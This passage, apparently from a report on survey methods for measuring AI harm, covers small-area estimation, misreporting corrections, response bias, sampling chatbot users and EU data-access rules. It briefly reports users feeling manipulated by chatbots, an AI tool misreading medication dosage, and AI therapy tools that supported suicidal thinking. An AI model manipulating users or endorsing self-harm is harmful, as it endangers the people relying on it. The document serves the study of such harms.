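The most important condition is a strong local predictor. The calculation below applies the Fay-Herriot formula to the example cells with 26 users and assumes that the analyst knows how the predictors relate to harm. The 31% and 63% figures are the averages from Buttice and Highton's two groups of questions.

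| Share of true differences between cells explained by predictors | Typical error (percentage points) | Correlation with true rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.46 |
| 31% | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 63% | 1.2 | 0.81 |

No set of records covers AI harm in every locality, as police records do for crime. Even when a harm is also a crime, as with voice-cloning fraud, police records would help only if police recorded that AI was involved. Census data on age and education can help predict who uses AI, but nobody has shown that they predict where users are harmed. AI harm is therefore closer to the top row than the bottom one. Crime researchers found that even police records can be weak predictors.

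Small-area estimation also requires real variation between areas, and we don't know how much AI harm varies. The running example simply assumes a standard deviation of 2 points. If harm differs more by age or health than by region, a map of regions would show little variation, and estimates for people with a particular illness might be more useful. Scams aimed at particular communities could produce larger local differences, but pooling tends to hide such concentrated harms.

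Receiving a false answer from a chatbot may be common enough for regional estimates, but a hospital admission caused by a chatbot's advice would probably be too rare. Merging categories of harm raises the count, as it did for crime, but makes the result harder to interpret. A combined rate of "any AI harm" would mainly reflect the most common and mildest events, just as simple assault makes up most of the violent crime rate.

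Fay and Diallo say their crime estimates improved more by combining 15 years of survey data than by using police records. Chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, and the products and their users have changed quickly, so data from earlier years would be a weaker guide to current harm.

A new survey could test its own model by interviewing, for example, 5,000 AI users in each of two or three regions. At a harm rate of 4%, this would give direct estimates with a margin of about half a percentage point before any design effect. The analyst could then give the model only 208 of those users per region, as in the running example, and compare its estimates with the direct ones. Choosing regions where researchers suspect unusually high harm would make the test more demanding, because pooling is most likely to fail there.

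## What probability surveys of AI harm have found

Mapping AI harm requires a probability survey that asks people about harms they have suffered, but few surveys do. The surveys described here produce direct estimates for a country or a few large groups, and none uses a small-area model to estimate harm. They also differ widely in what they count as harm, from seeing a fake video to being depicted in one.

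### The Ada-Turing survey of UK adults

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* asks about several harms. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, from the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), confirms that the respondents came from NatCen's probability-based panel. NatCen chose people at random and invited them to join the panel.

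In October and November 2024, the researchers invited 5,650 randomly chosen panel members, and 3,513 of them (62%) answered. This response rate excludes people who had earlier refused to join the panel. Most respondents answered online, but interviewers phoned 222 people who did not use the internet or preferred a call.

One question covered four types of online harm that "may have been AI-generated". About 67% of adults had experienced at least one of them a few times or more, and 39% had done so many times. The figures for each type were:

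| Type of harm | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| False information | 61% |
| Financial fraud or scams | 58% |
| Deepfake images or videos | 58% |
| Content promoting violence, abuse or hate | 39% |

These percentages add up to 216. If they all use the same cut-off as the 67%, people who reported any harm reported an average of about three of the four types.

Age made a large difference for some harms. Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% had encountered deepfakes and 81% false information. Among those aged 65 to 74, 53% had encountered false information, but 57% reported fraud, almost the same as the national figure. Men reported every type of harm more often than women. The researchers suggest that women may see less of this content because they limit what they do and post online. If so, women's lower rates partly reflect a burden that the question does not measure.

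Only 40% of the public had used a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Many of the people who reported harm must therefore have been harmed by other people's use of AI, so the right denominator for harm rates is all residents.

The survey also shows that a good national sample can be too small to measure harm in local subgroups. The researchers wanted at least 380 respondents from each minority ethnic group they studied, about as many as the running example needed in each cell. They reached 433 Asian or Asian British people. But the panel had only 353 Black or Black British members, and only 198 answered, though the researchers invited all of them. For a figure near 58%, a simple random sample of 198 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If a harm affected 4% of the group, a sample of this size would include about eight cases on average, or fewer than one in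 each of 12 regions.

The researchers had assessed nine survey providers and chosen the one best able to reach enough people from different backgrounds. Even so, a larger budget would not have produced more Black respondents from this panel unless new members were recruited.

The four UK nations were also hard to compare, with 2,937 respondents in England, 255 in Scotland, 165 in Wales and 156 in Northern Ireland. The researchers reported some differences between the nations in attitudes to regulation but did not test them for statistical significance. They also think their sample under-represents people with few digital skills, because the panel held little information that could identify them.

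### Exposure to online harm, or harm from AI?

The question behind the 67% asked about harms that "may have been" AI-generated, so a respondent who saw a false news story without knowing who or what wrote it could truthfully say yes. The figure is often read as the share of people harmed by AI. *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release about the survey, makes a stronger claim than the question supports, saying that two thirds of the public had encountered "some form of AI-related harm".

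For each type of harm, at least 20% of respondents said they were unsure whether AI had generated what they saw. If these people are not already in the 61% for false information, counting them all as cases would raise that figure to at least 81%. The question also doesn't establish a minimum for the share who saw false information that AI had actually produced.

An earlier survey suggests that much of the 67% may reflect online harm in general. In a report published in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, the Alan Turing Institute (2023) found that 66% of British adults in its sample had witnessed harmful content online, including 86% of those aged 18 to 34. This shows that a figure of about two thirds was possible before generative AI was in wide use. However, the two surveys used different questions, so their similar results do not rule out an effect of AI.

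The published percentages also lack the timeframe, such as the past 12 months, and the single countable event that a harm rate needs. They group people who deleted a scam message with people who sent the scammer their savings.

Survey length partly explains the broad wording. Modhvadia writes in *How do people feel about AI?*, a set of slides about the project, that the first wave covered 17 uses of AI in a split design, where each person answered only some of the questions, and that this made it harder to study small groups within a national sample. In the second wave, the researchers asked everyone every question. This kept the groups as large as possible, but it meant the researchers could not give people who reported a harm a separate set of follow-up questions.

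### Sexual deepfakes of children

The surveys that come closest to measuring a true harm rate are about AI-generated sexual images of children. They are part of Disrupting Harm, a research project by UNICEF, Interpol and ECPAT International, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) gives results from nine countries for a specific event (someone used AI to create sexual images or videos of the child), population (internet users aged 12 to 17) and period (one year).

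UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports that UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos conducted household surveys of about 1,000 children and 1,000 parents or caregivers in each country. The samples covered 91% to 100% of each country. Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm Data Insight 6* (2023) reports that in the project's first round, researchers drew a stratified random sample of clusters, and interviewers found homes within each cluster by a "random walk", a set route from a random starting point. This is close to a probability sample, although a random walk does not usually give each home an exactly known chance of selection.

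The next table shows the results. The third column is a rough conversion of the weighted percentages into numbers of respondents.

| Country | Share in the past year | Respondents, out of about 1,000 | Estimated number of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 43 | 5,300 |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 41 | 47,000 |
| Brazil | 3.0% | 30 | 502,000 |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 22 | 96,000 |
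| Mexico | 1.4% | 14 | 180,000 |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 12 | 280,000 |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 6 | 1,200 |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 6 | 2,300 |
| Montenegro | 0.4% | 4 | 200 |

The total of 1.1 million children is based on about 180 respondents. About 12 of them were in Pakistan, which accounts for a quarter of the total. An exact confidence interval for 12 cases among 1,000 runs from 0.6% to 2.1%, or from about 145,000 to 490,000 children in Pakistan, and clustering would widen it further. UNICEF's earlier statement, which covers 11 countries, says that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" such abuse, but that number is also an estimate, which UNICEF calculated from the survey percentages, population figures and estimated rates of internet use.

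The samples are large enough to compare countries but not to estimate harm in subgroups within them. The nine percentages have a variance of about 2.3, and simple random sampling would account for only about 0.2 of that. A Fay-Herriot model would therefore give each country's own estimate about 90% of the weight, compared with 21% for a cell in the running example. But in Armenia, for example, an analyst would have about six cases to divide among all regions, ages and sexes. In the project's first round, Safe Online could study the links between online and in-person violence in only seven countries, because the samples from the other countries contained too few cases.

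Differences in reporting may also explain part of the variation between countries. North Macedonia's rate is seven times that of neighbouring Serbia. UNICEF warns that cultural norms, awareness of abuse and willingness to disclose it can affect such comparisons. It also notes that the figures may be too low because children may not know that such images of them exist.

Some children may not recognise that AI was involved in a harm. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) reports that where few children used AI, a substantial number did not know what it was. People may also blame AI when it was not involved. A young woman in Montenegro told the researchers that someone had put her head on another person's body in a photo. She could be certain that the image was fake without knowing whether AI was used, because ordinary editing software can produce the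 same result.

The sampling frame also has a gap. UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* notes that its results represent only children who use the internet. Someone can make a sexual deepfake of a child who never goes online, so the surveys miss some possible victims.

Even so, a survey finds cases that official records miss. UNICEF found that, across 21 countries and a wider range of online sexual abuse, victims reported fewer than 1% of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and told nobody about more than 40%.

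### Surveys of people who use AI

Other surveys ask users about their own experiences with AI products. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll by Elon University in the United States. The poll questioned 1,505 adults, 1,163 of whom used large language models. Of these users, 22% said they had felt manipulated, and 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. In a simple random sample of 1,163 users, the 22% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

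Rainie and Anderson call their sample nationally representative, but that does not mean it is a probability sample. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, use the same phrase for 2,002 people recruited through Prolific, a website where volunteers sign up for studies. Their sample matches the UK population on age, gender and region, but any given adult's chance of being in it is unknown.

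The Elon poll also shows how much the answers depend on wording. Although 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent to think for themselves, only 8% said AI had worsened their critical thinking, and 42% said AI had improved it. An analyst could use these answers to support a harm rate of 39% or 8%, but neither figure shows whether people's thinking had changed. The word "manipulated" is also broad and could describe a chatbot's flattery or a conversation that led someone to a disastrous decision.

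The American Foundation for the Blind's *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* has more concrete examples. It asked people whether mistakes by three types of AI tool had ever hurt them or made their lives harder:

| AI tool | Disabled users who described harm | Nondisabled users who described harm |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-activated AI | 121 | 76 |
| Descriptions of images | 91 | 15 |
| Captions | 72 | 15 |

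The examples range from minor to dangerous. One tool sent profanity to a colleague. Another read the label on a tube of skin medication and told the user to chew four tablets twice a day. The user spotted the mistake. Four participants described safety-related harms from AI used for therapy, including AI that supported suicidal thinking.

These are counts of participants, not estimates for all disabled people, and the smallest groups are very small, with only 35 blind or low-vision participants having ridden in a self-driving vehicle. The study is most useful for identifying harms that a larger probability survey should ask about. Designers of a general survey would be unlikely to include a question about medication labels unless they had read accounts like these.

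Some existing samples are large enough for regional estimates. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people at randomly chosen addresses and found that 59% had used generative AI in the past three months. It asked about AI use, perceived risks and concern, but not about harm suffered. The survey included about 18,000 users, an average of 1,500 in each of the UK's 12 regions and nations. If it had asked about a harm with a 4% rate, the regional estimates would have had a coefficient of variation of about 0.13 before any design effect, which is low enough for most statistical offices to publish. Splitting the users into 96 cells would leave about 190 in each and raise the coefficient to about 0.36, so the cell estimates would still need a model.

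### Harms that people cannot see or remember

Respondents can report an AI harm only if they notice it and connect it to AI. They often miss that connection when they can't see how a decision was made. In the Ada-Turing survey, 18% of people had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% had heard of its use to judge whether someone will repay a loan. The researchers did not ask about direct experience of these uses because people would probably struggle to say whether they had any.

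Suppose 5% of claimants lose their benefits because of errors by an AI system, and only people who have heard of such systems could name AI as the cause. If 18% of claimants had heard of them, a survey would find a rate of at most 0.9%, apart from any false reports. Claimants may be better informed than the general public, but those who know that such systems exist may still not know whether one decided their case.

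Respondents may also blame AI when it played no part. In the American Foundation for the Blind's study, 27.7% of disabled participants and 10.8% of nondisabled participants had been refused some form of healthcare or coverage in the past two years. Among those refused, 47% of disabled participants and 35% of nondisabled participants suspected AI was involved. Multiplying these figures gives about 13% of all disabled participants and 4% of all nondisabled participants with a refusal they suspected involved AI. The foundation says it is impossible to determine which refusals AI prompted. Most of the gap between the two groups arises because disabled participants were refused more often, which might have been true without AI.

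Respondents also forget minor events and sometimes report an older event as if it had happened within the period in question. If 4% of people suffer a harm each year and a tenth of the previous year's victims misdate it, their reports could raise the estimate by up to 0.4 percentage points. A panel survey can reduce such errors by asking only about the time since the last interview. Asking whether something has "ever" happened avoids misdating but does not give a yearly rate.

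### How misreporting changes the rate

Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmed people who report the harm, and specificity is the share of unharmed people who correctly say that they were not harmed. If p is the true rate, then:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The rate of harm measured by a survey includes both true and false reports. Suppose the true rate is 1%, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 98%. Of 10,000 people, 100 suffered the harm, and 80 of them report it. Another 198 people, 2% of the remaining 9,900, wrongly report it. The measured rate is then 2.8%, and 71% of the reports are false.

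Even good specificity is not enough to measure rare harms accurately, because unharmed people far outnumber harmed people and could mistakenly report harm. The table uses the same sensitivity and specificity throughout.

| True rate | Rate in the survey | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.2% | 93% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 71% |
| 4% | 5.1% | 38% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 18% |

A harm with a true rate of 1% is five times as common as one with a true rate of 0.2%, but it looks only about 1.3 times as common in the survey. At a true rate of 10%, the survey's figure is nearly right, but only because false reports almost cancel out missed cases.

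Neither a larger sample nor partial pooling removes the bias from misreporting. In the running example, where the true rates average 4%, the model would pull the cells' estimates towards 5.1%. Misreporting also makes real differences between cells harder to detect, because it shrinks the standard deviation of their reported rates from 2 percentage points to about 1.6 and the false reports add sampling noise. The shrinkage weight for a cell with 26 users falls from 0.21 to 0.12, so the cell's own respondents have even less influence on its estimate.

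Specificity may also differ between groups. Suppose the true rate is 1% among both young and old people, but specificity is 95% for the young and 98% for the old. The measured rates would be 5.8% for the young and 2.8% for the old. Age would look like a strong predictor, and the model would predict high rates wherever many young people live. The large age differences in the Ada-Turing survey may be real, but they could partly reflect how readily each age group suspects AI.

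### Better questions and follow-up interviews

The easiest way to reduce false reports is to ask a narrower question. "In the past 12 months, did you lose money because you acted on an answer from a chatbot?" is much less likely to produce them than "Have you experienced harm from AI?" With a true rate of 1% and sensitivity of 80%, raising specificity from 98% to 99.5% would cut the share of reports that are false from 71% to 38%.

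The deepfake surveys suggest that high specificity is achievable. In Montenegro, 0.4% of surveyed children reported harm. Even if every report was false, the false-report rate among unharmed children was only about 0.4%, or at most about 1% after allowing for sampling error, so specificity was probably at least 99%. However, there were only about four reports, and all of them could be mistaken.

Narrow questions can also miss more cases. If sensitivity fell to 50% while specificity rose to 99.5%, a survey would show almost exactly the true rate of 1%. But about half of the reports would be false, and the survey would miss half of the victims. Because these errors cancel out nationally, the national estimate could be right while the estimate for every subgroup with a different balance of errors is wrong.

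Asking about the event before asking about AI makes the uncertainty easier to see. Most people know whether an insurer refused to pay for a treatment, even if they can't know how it decided. In the healthcare example, 27.7% of disabled participants had a refusal, so at most 27.7% had one caused by AI. The 13% who suspected AI could be higher or lower than the true share. Perhaps only the organisation that made the decision can narrow the range for harms of this kind.

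Follow-up interviews work well when the respondent has evidence, such as a saved conversation or a bank record. The US crime survey described earlier similarly asks short screening questions, then collects a detailed report on each incident. Suppose a survey of 2,500 users finds 70 reports of a harm with a true rate of 1%. About 20 would be true and 50 false. If interviewers could tell the true reports from the false ones, the confirmed rate would be 0.8%, with an exact interval from about 0.5% to 1.2%.

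The remaining error would come from about five victims among the 2,430 people who reported nothing. If interviewers called back 200 of these people at random, they would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no missed victims. Follow-ups therefore remove false reports far more easily than they measure sensitivity, and a confirmed rate is best read as a minimum.

### Correcting the estimate

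A survey team that knows the sensitivity and specificity can reverse the misreporting formula. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect test:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the observed rate of 2.8% (2.78% before rounding), this gives (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 1%. The correction removes the bias but adds noise. With 2,500 users, the corrected interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.8%, even if both error rates are known exactly.

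For a rare harm, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. The next table shows the corrected rate for an observed rate of 2.78% under different assumed error rates.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 98% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 97% | −0.3% |
| 60% | 98% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 98% | 0.8% |

A one-point error in specificity can more than double the estimate or make it negative, while a much larger error in sensitivity changes it only modestly. The analyst therefore needs a very accurate figure for specificity and has to get it from a validation sample, a group of people whose true status is known.

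Such a sample would have to be large. If the team estimated specificity from 500 people known to be unharmed, and 98% of them answered correctly, the uncertainty in that estimate alone would widen the corrected interval to between zero and about 2.8%. It is also hard to establish that someone has not been harmed, particularly by a decision they never saw.

Known victims are easier to find, but they may not be typical. A bank could identify customers who lost money to a confirmed voice-cloning scam, and researchers could check how many of them report it in a survey. Those customers have already noticed the fraud and told the bank, so they are probably more likely than other victims to report it in the survey. The study would overestimate the survey's sensitivity, and the corrected rate would be too low.

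The correction is unreliable in small cells. If the true rate were 1% in all 96 cells of the running example, about 46 of them would have no reports among their 26 users. The formula would estimate a rate of −2.6% in each of those cells and 2.4% in a cell with a single report. A Bayesian small-area model can avoid impossible values by treating sensitivity and specificity as unknowns with their own prior distributions. It can also let them differ by age or education if there are validation data for each group.

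Without validation data, the result depends on the priors. An observed rate of 2.8% fits a true rate of 1% with a specificity of 98% as well as it fits a true rate of zero with a specificity of 97.2%. Interviewing more people with the same question would not show which is right.

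## Can users of AI products be sampled representatively?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a random sample of AI users, but no public register lists them. Researchers can draw a random sample of addresses and ask residents whether they use AI, or draw a random sample of accounts from the company that runs a product. An address sample can represent nearly the whole population, but it contains few users of any small product. Researchers can reach as many users as they want by sampling accounts, but one person may have several accounts, several people may share one, and the company controls the list.

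### Sampling by address

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. It found that 2,605 of the 5,119 respondents used AI chatbots. The survey is almost the same size as the running example, which has 5,000 adults and 2,500 users.

The respondents belong to a standing panel. Since 2018, Pew has recruited members by writing to a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address file and asking the adult with the next birthday to take part. In February 2026 it invited 5,854 panel members to answer questions about AI, and 87% did. But that figure excludes people who had refused to join the panel or had since left it. The next table shows what happened to 1,000 people from the original sample.

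| Stage | Share who continued | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the recruitment survey | 12% | 120 |
| Agreed to join the panel | 74% | 89 |
| Were still active in February 2026 | 40% | 36 |
| Answered the survey about AI | 87% | 31 |

The cumulative response rate is therefore about 3%.

### What a 3% response rate does to a harm rate

A low response rate makes a large bias possible but does not show that one exists. Suppose 4% of the users who answer a survey report a harm. If 87% of the selected users answered, the true rate among those selected must be between 3.5% (if no nonrespondents suffered the harm) and 16.5% (if all of them did). If only 3% answered, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 97%.

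Those extremes are absurd, and the actual bias depends on how much more or less willing harmed people are to respond. If p is the true rate and harmed users are k times as likely to respond as other users, then:

estimated rate = k × p ÷ (k × p + 1 − p)

If the true rate of harm is 4%, the survey estimate is 2.0% when harmed users are half as likely to respond as other users, 4.0% when they are equally likely, and 7.7% when they are twice as likely. The overall response rate does not affect the bias if the ratio between the two groups' response rates stays the same, so a survey answered by 6% of harmed users and 3% of other users is as biased as one answered by 60% and 30%.

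Weighting removes the bias if the weighting variables account for the difference in willingness to answer surveys. About half of the chatbot users in the Pew survey use chatbots daily. Suppose 6% of daily users and 2% of other users suffer a harm, so the true rate is 4%. If daily users are half as likely to answer surveys, they will make up only a third of the sample, and the estimate will be 3.3%. Weighting them up to half of the sample restores the true rate.

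Suppose harmed daily users are also half as likely to answer as other daily users, perhaps because they are embarrassed or unwell. The measured rate among daily users would be 3.1%, and the weighted total would be 2.5%. Weighting by frequency of use cannot correct this, because the daily users who answer differ from those who don't.

Even the correction for daily use needs a reliable figure for how many people use chatbots daily, which no census provides. Gottfried and colleagues weight their sample by how often people use the internet, which is only a rough substitute. They also weight by more variables than most surveys do, including age, education, race, religion, volunteering and voting in the 2024 election. Including volunteering makes sense because volunteers are probably more willing to answer surveys. But none of these variables measures whether AI has harmed someone, so a bias like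 the one in Metrick and Wang's election polls could remain.

Panel members have answered earlier surveys, so researchers can use those answers to compare the 13% who skipped a survey with the 87% who answered it. They know far less about the 88% who never answered the recruitment survey. The most direct test would be to choose a few hundred of these people at random, offer them much more money, send interviewers to their homes and see whether their harm rate differs.

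### People outside the address sample

The Postal Service file covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Missing a tenth of the population has a limited effect on a national estimate. If the harm rate were 4% among people in the file and 8% among the missing tenth, the true rate would be 4.4%. But the same gap could severely bias a study of homeless people.

The survey also leaves out people in institutions, such as prisons and nursing homes, and anyone who cannot be interviewed in English or Spanish. It includes people who are offline or prefer the phone, through 189 telephone interviews. Leaving out offline adults would have little effect on a rate of harm among chatbot users, but a rate among all residents should include them because other people's use of AI can still harm them.

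Minors need a separate sample. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17 who live with their parents. Its margin of error was 3.3 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 880, or 17 teenagers per state. The survey excluded teenagers in care or living on their own, some of whom may be at unusually high risk.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a harm survey for this age group, reported in *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms*. They used a probability-based panel and asked about 20 online platforms, including social media, messaging and email. In the four weeks before the survey, 13.5% of the teenagers had seen unwanted sexual images online and 9.6% had seen content encouraging self-harm. The researchers could also compare platforms: 42.8% of TikTok users blamed TikTok for disrupted sleep, while 28.3%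 of Instagram users blamed Instagram.

A survey of AI products could copy this design, with its fixed period, specific events and separate rates for each product's users. But the original sample had only 482 teenagers from 47 states, about ten per state. If 3% of them used a particular chatbot, the sample would include only about 14 of its users nationwide.

### The cost of finding users of rare products

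The same difficulty affects adults. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the share of adults who use each of seven chatbots. Pew asked everyone about ChatGPT but only half the sample about each of the others. The table converts the weighted shares into approximate numbers of respondents. The last column shows how many interviews it would take to find 400 users in every state and Washington, DC (20,400 users in total). With 400 users and a harm rate of 4%, a state's direct estimate would have a coefficient of variation of about 0.25.

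| Product | Share of adults who use it | Users found by the survey | Interviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot | 49% | 2,605 | 42,000 |
| ChatGPT | 44% | 2,250 | 46,000 |
| Gemini | 24% | 615 | 85,000 |
| Copilot | 17% | 434 | 120,000 |
| Meta AI | 14% | 359 | 146,000 |
| Grok | 8% | 205 | 255,000 |
| Claude | 6% | 153 | 340,000 |
| Character.ai | 3% | 77 | 680,000 |

The survey found about 77 users of Character.ai, a service for talking to AI characters, or one or two per state. Asking the whole sample would have found about 154, or three per state. The 680,000 interviews required are nearly three times the number of people in the US crime survey each year. Because the 3% rate of use is rounded, the requirement could be from about 580,000 to 820,000, and a design effect would raise it further. The calculation also assumes that the number of interviews and the rate of use are the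 same in every state.

Most of these interviews could be very short, since 97% of people would be finished after one question. But if 12% responded, as in the panel's recruitment surveys, the researchers would still have to contact about 5.7 million households.

A small-area model can't make up for so few users. With the variances from the running example, a state with three sampled Character.ai users would have a shrinkage weight of 0.03. Its estimate would be 97% prediction, and that prediction would be based on only 154 users across the whole survey.

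Sampling by address works much better for chatbots in general. A survey of 42,000 adults would be large, but the UK government's survey of AI use had more than 30,000 respondents. Estimates for 12 large regions, instead of the 50 states and DC, would need only about 10,000.

### Surveys disagree about who is a user

An address sample also needs a question that identifies users, and the wording matters. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults said in February 2026 that they "ever use" an AI chatbot. In May, 65% of respondents to the Elon University poll said they had used a large language model in the past week. The Elon definition is stricter, so it should have produced the lower figure. Weekly use in the Pew survey was between 34% and 49%, since 34% of adults used chatbots at least several times a week and another 15% used them less often.

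Three months of growth is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 16 points. Among individual products, the surveys differ most on Google's Gemini, which 38% had used in the past week according to the Elon poll but only 24% ever use according to Pew. For ChatGPT, Rainie and Anderson report that 43% of adults had used it in the past week, about the same as the 44% who ever use it in the Pew survey. The figures for Copilot and Meta AI are also close.

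Google builds Gemini into other products, so some people in the Elon poll may have counted AI answers in search results. Pew Research Center asked about these separately and found that 60% of adults read AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure. The Elon respondents may also be keener on technology than the average adult.

If 2% of all residents were harmed by their own use of AI, the rate among users would be 4.1% with the Pew figure and 3.1% with the Elon figure. A survey of harm should therefore ask about named products and recent use, and count search summaries separately. Part of the rise in Pew's figure from 33% in 2024 to 49% could also come from new wording, because until 2026 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots.

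### Sampling from a company's accounts

A company can use a database query to find 400 users of its own product in every state. Meta has already surveyed a random sample of Instagram users about harm in its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey. Internal slides that became a court exhibit describe the survey (Instagram, 2024).

In June and July 2021, the company asked a random sample of Instagram users about 22 problems, ranging from unwanted sexual advances and seeing someone threaten self-harm to seeing too many adverts. Each person answered questions about five of these problems, chosen at random, and said whether each had happened in the past week, longer ago, or never. People who reported any problems then answered detailed questions about one, such as where on Instagram it happened and what they did about it.

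According to the slides, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one problem in the past seven days. This figure includes people who were only annoyed by adverts, so it is not a harm rate. It is also lower than the share who had experienced any of the 22 problems, because nobody answered questions about more than five. The results for individual problems are more useful. For example, among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts.

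According to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a page by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, almost 240,000 users took part in the survey. Each user answered five of the 22 questions, which gives about 55,000 answers per problem on average. If all the users had come from one country and been spread evenly over the 96 cells of the running example, each cell would have had about 570 respondents per problem. Direct estimates would then have been precise enough to publish without a model for any problem with a rate of about 4%.

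The seven-day period suits common problems, because people remember last week fairly well, but it works badly for rare ones. If 4% of users experience a harm once a year, only about 0.08% experience it in any given week, so 55,000 answers would include about 42 cases.

### Where account lists go wrong

A random sample of accounts overrepresents people who have more than one. Someone with separate accounts for work and home is twice as likely to be selected as someone with a single account. Suppose 20% of users have two accounts and a harm rate of 8%, while the rest have one account and a rate of 3%. The true rate is 4%, but a random sample of accounts would give about 4.7%. Researchers can correct this by asking respondents how many accounts they have and dividing each person's weight by that number. Shared accounts are harder to handle, because a parent who answers the survey may not know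 what happened to a child who uses the same account.

**Some use leaves no account to sample.** People can use some chatbots without logging in, read AI summaries in a search engine, or talk to a shop's assistant without knowing which company's model it uses. Many people also use several products. In the Elon poll, 41% of adults, or about 63% of weekly users, had used two or more chatbots in the past week. They may not remember which product gave them bad advice, and a researcher who merged several companies' user lists would count them more than once.

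**Location and age are uncertain.** A small-area model has to place every respondent in a cell. The Instagram records had no gender for 27.2% of respondents. The company asked for age at the end of the questionnaire, so it knew the ages of only the 67.5% who finished. People who reported a problem had to answer extra questions before the one about age. If those questions made some of them give up, the harm rates for each age group are too low. Asking about age and region at the start would avoid this, though some children would still lie about their age.

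**Surveys of current users miss people who have left.** Rainie and Anderson found that 51% of chatbot users had completely abandoned a particular chatbot because of poor or inaccurate answers. Suppose a product harms 4% of its users in a year, and half of those people close their accounts, compared with 10% of other users. A survey of the remaining accounts would find a harm rate of 2.3%. The company could instead sample everyone who had an account at any time during the year, if it still has their contact details and may lawfully use them. Neither survey can reach people who have died, so both miss the most serious cases.

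**Users can ignore the company's survey too.** But with an account list, unlike an address list, the company knows how often nonrespondents use the product, so it can weight by actual use instead of a rough substitute such as internet use. Instagram added records of sessions and time spent to its survey data. Weighting by use could largely solve the problem of heavy users ignoring surveys, but not the problem of harmed users ignoring them.

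**The company chooses the questions, the sample and whether anyone sees the results.** In documents for the US Senate, Bejar (2023) calls the Instagram work "a very thorough and methodical survey program", but the public learned of it only because he became a whistleblower. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that the company does not share survey results "in general" and that such surveys are "notoriously problematic" (Claims Journal, *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude*, 2026).

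In *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026) say they are building a regular survey of US teenagers about harms on each social media platform, with Meta's internal survey as a starting point. It will put the company's questions to a sample the company does not control, but with far fewer respondents.

### What European law lets researchers obtain

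The law could force companies to open their records, and the European Union has gone furthest in doing this. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

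From then on, Article 40 of the Act will apply to ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain its two kinds of access:

- Under Article 40(4), researchers whom regulators have vetted can request internal data for research on "systemic risks" in the EU. These include risks to public health, minors and mental well-being.
- Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. This is of little use for measuring harm, because most conversations with a chatbot are private.

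It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but many people chat without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not decided. If the chat function is not covered, researchers might get data about search results but not about conversations in which people asked for medical or emotional advice.

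There is also little experience with such requests. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reports that the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), officials were still meeting platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first requests. One early user is the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which is investigating whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

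Even a successful request may not produce a survey, because Article 40(4) gives researchers access to data but does not clearly entitle them to make OpenAI send its users a questionnaire. They could still usefully ask for the number of active accounts by region, age band and frequency of use. These counts would contain no names and would help fill the gap that the census leaves in the poststratification table, although researchers would still have to estimate the number of people from the number of accounts.

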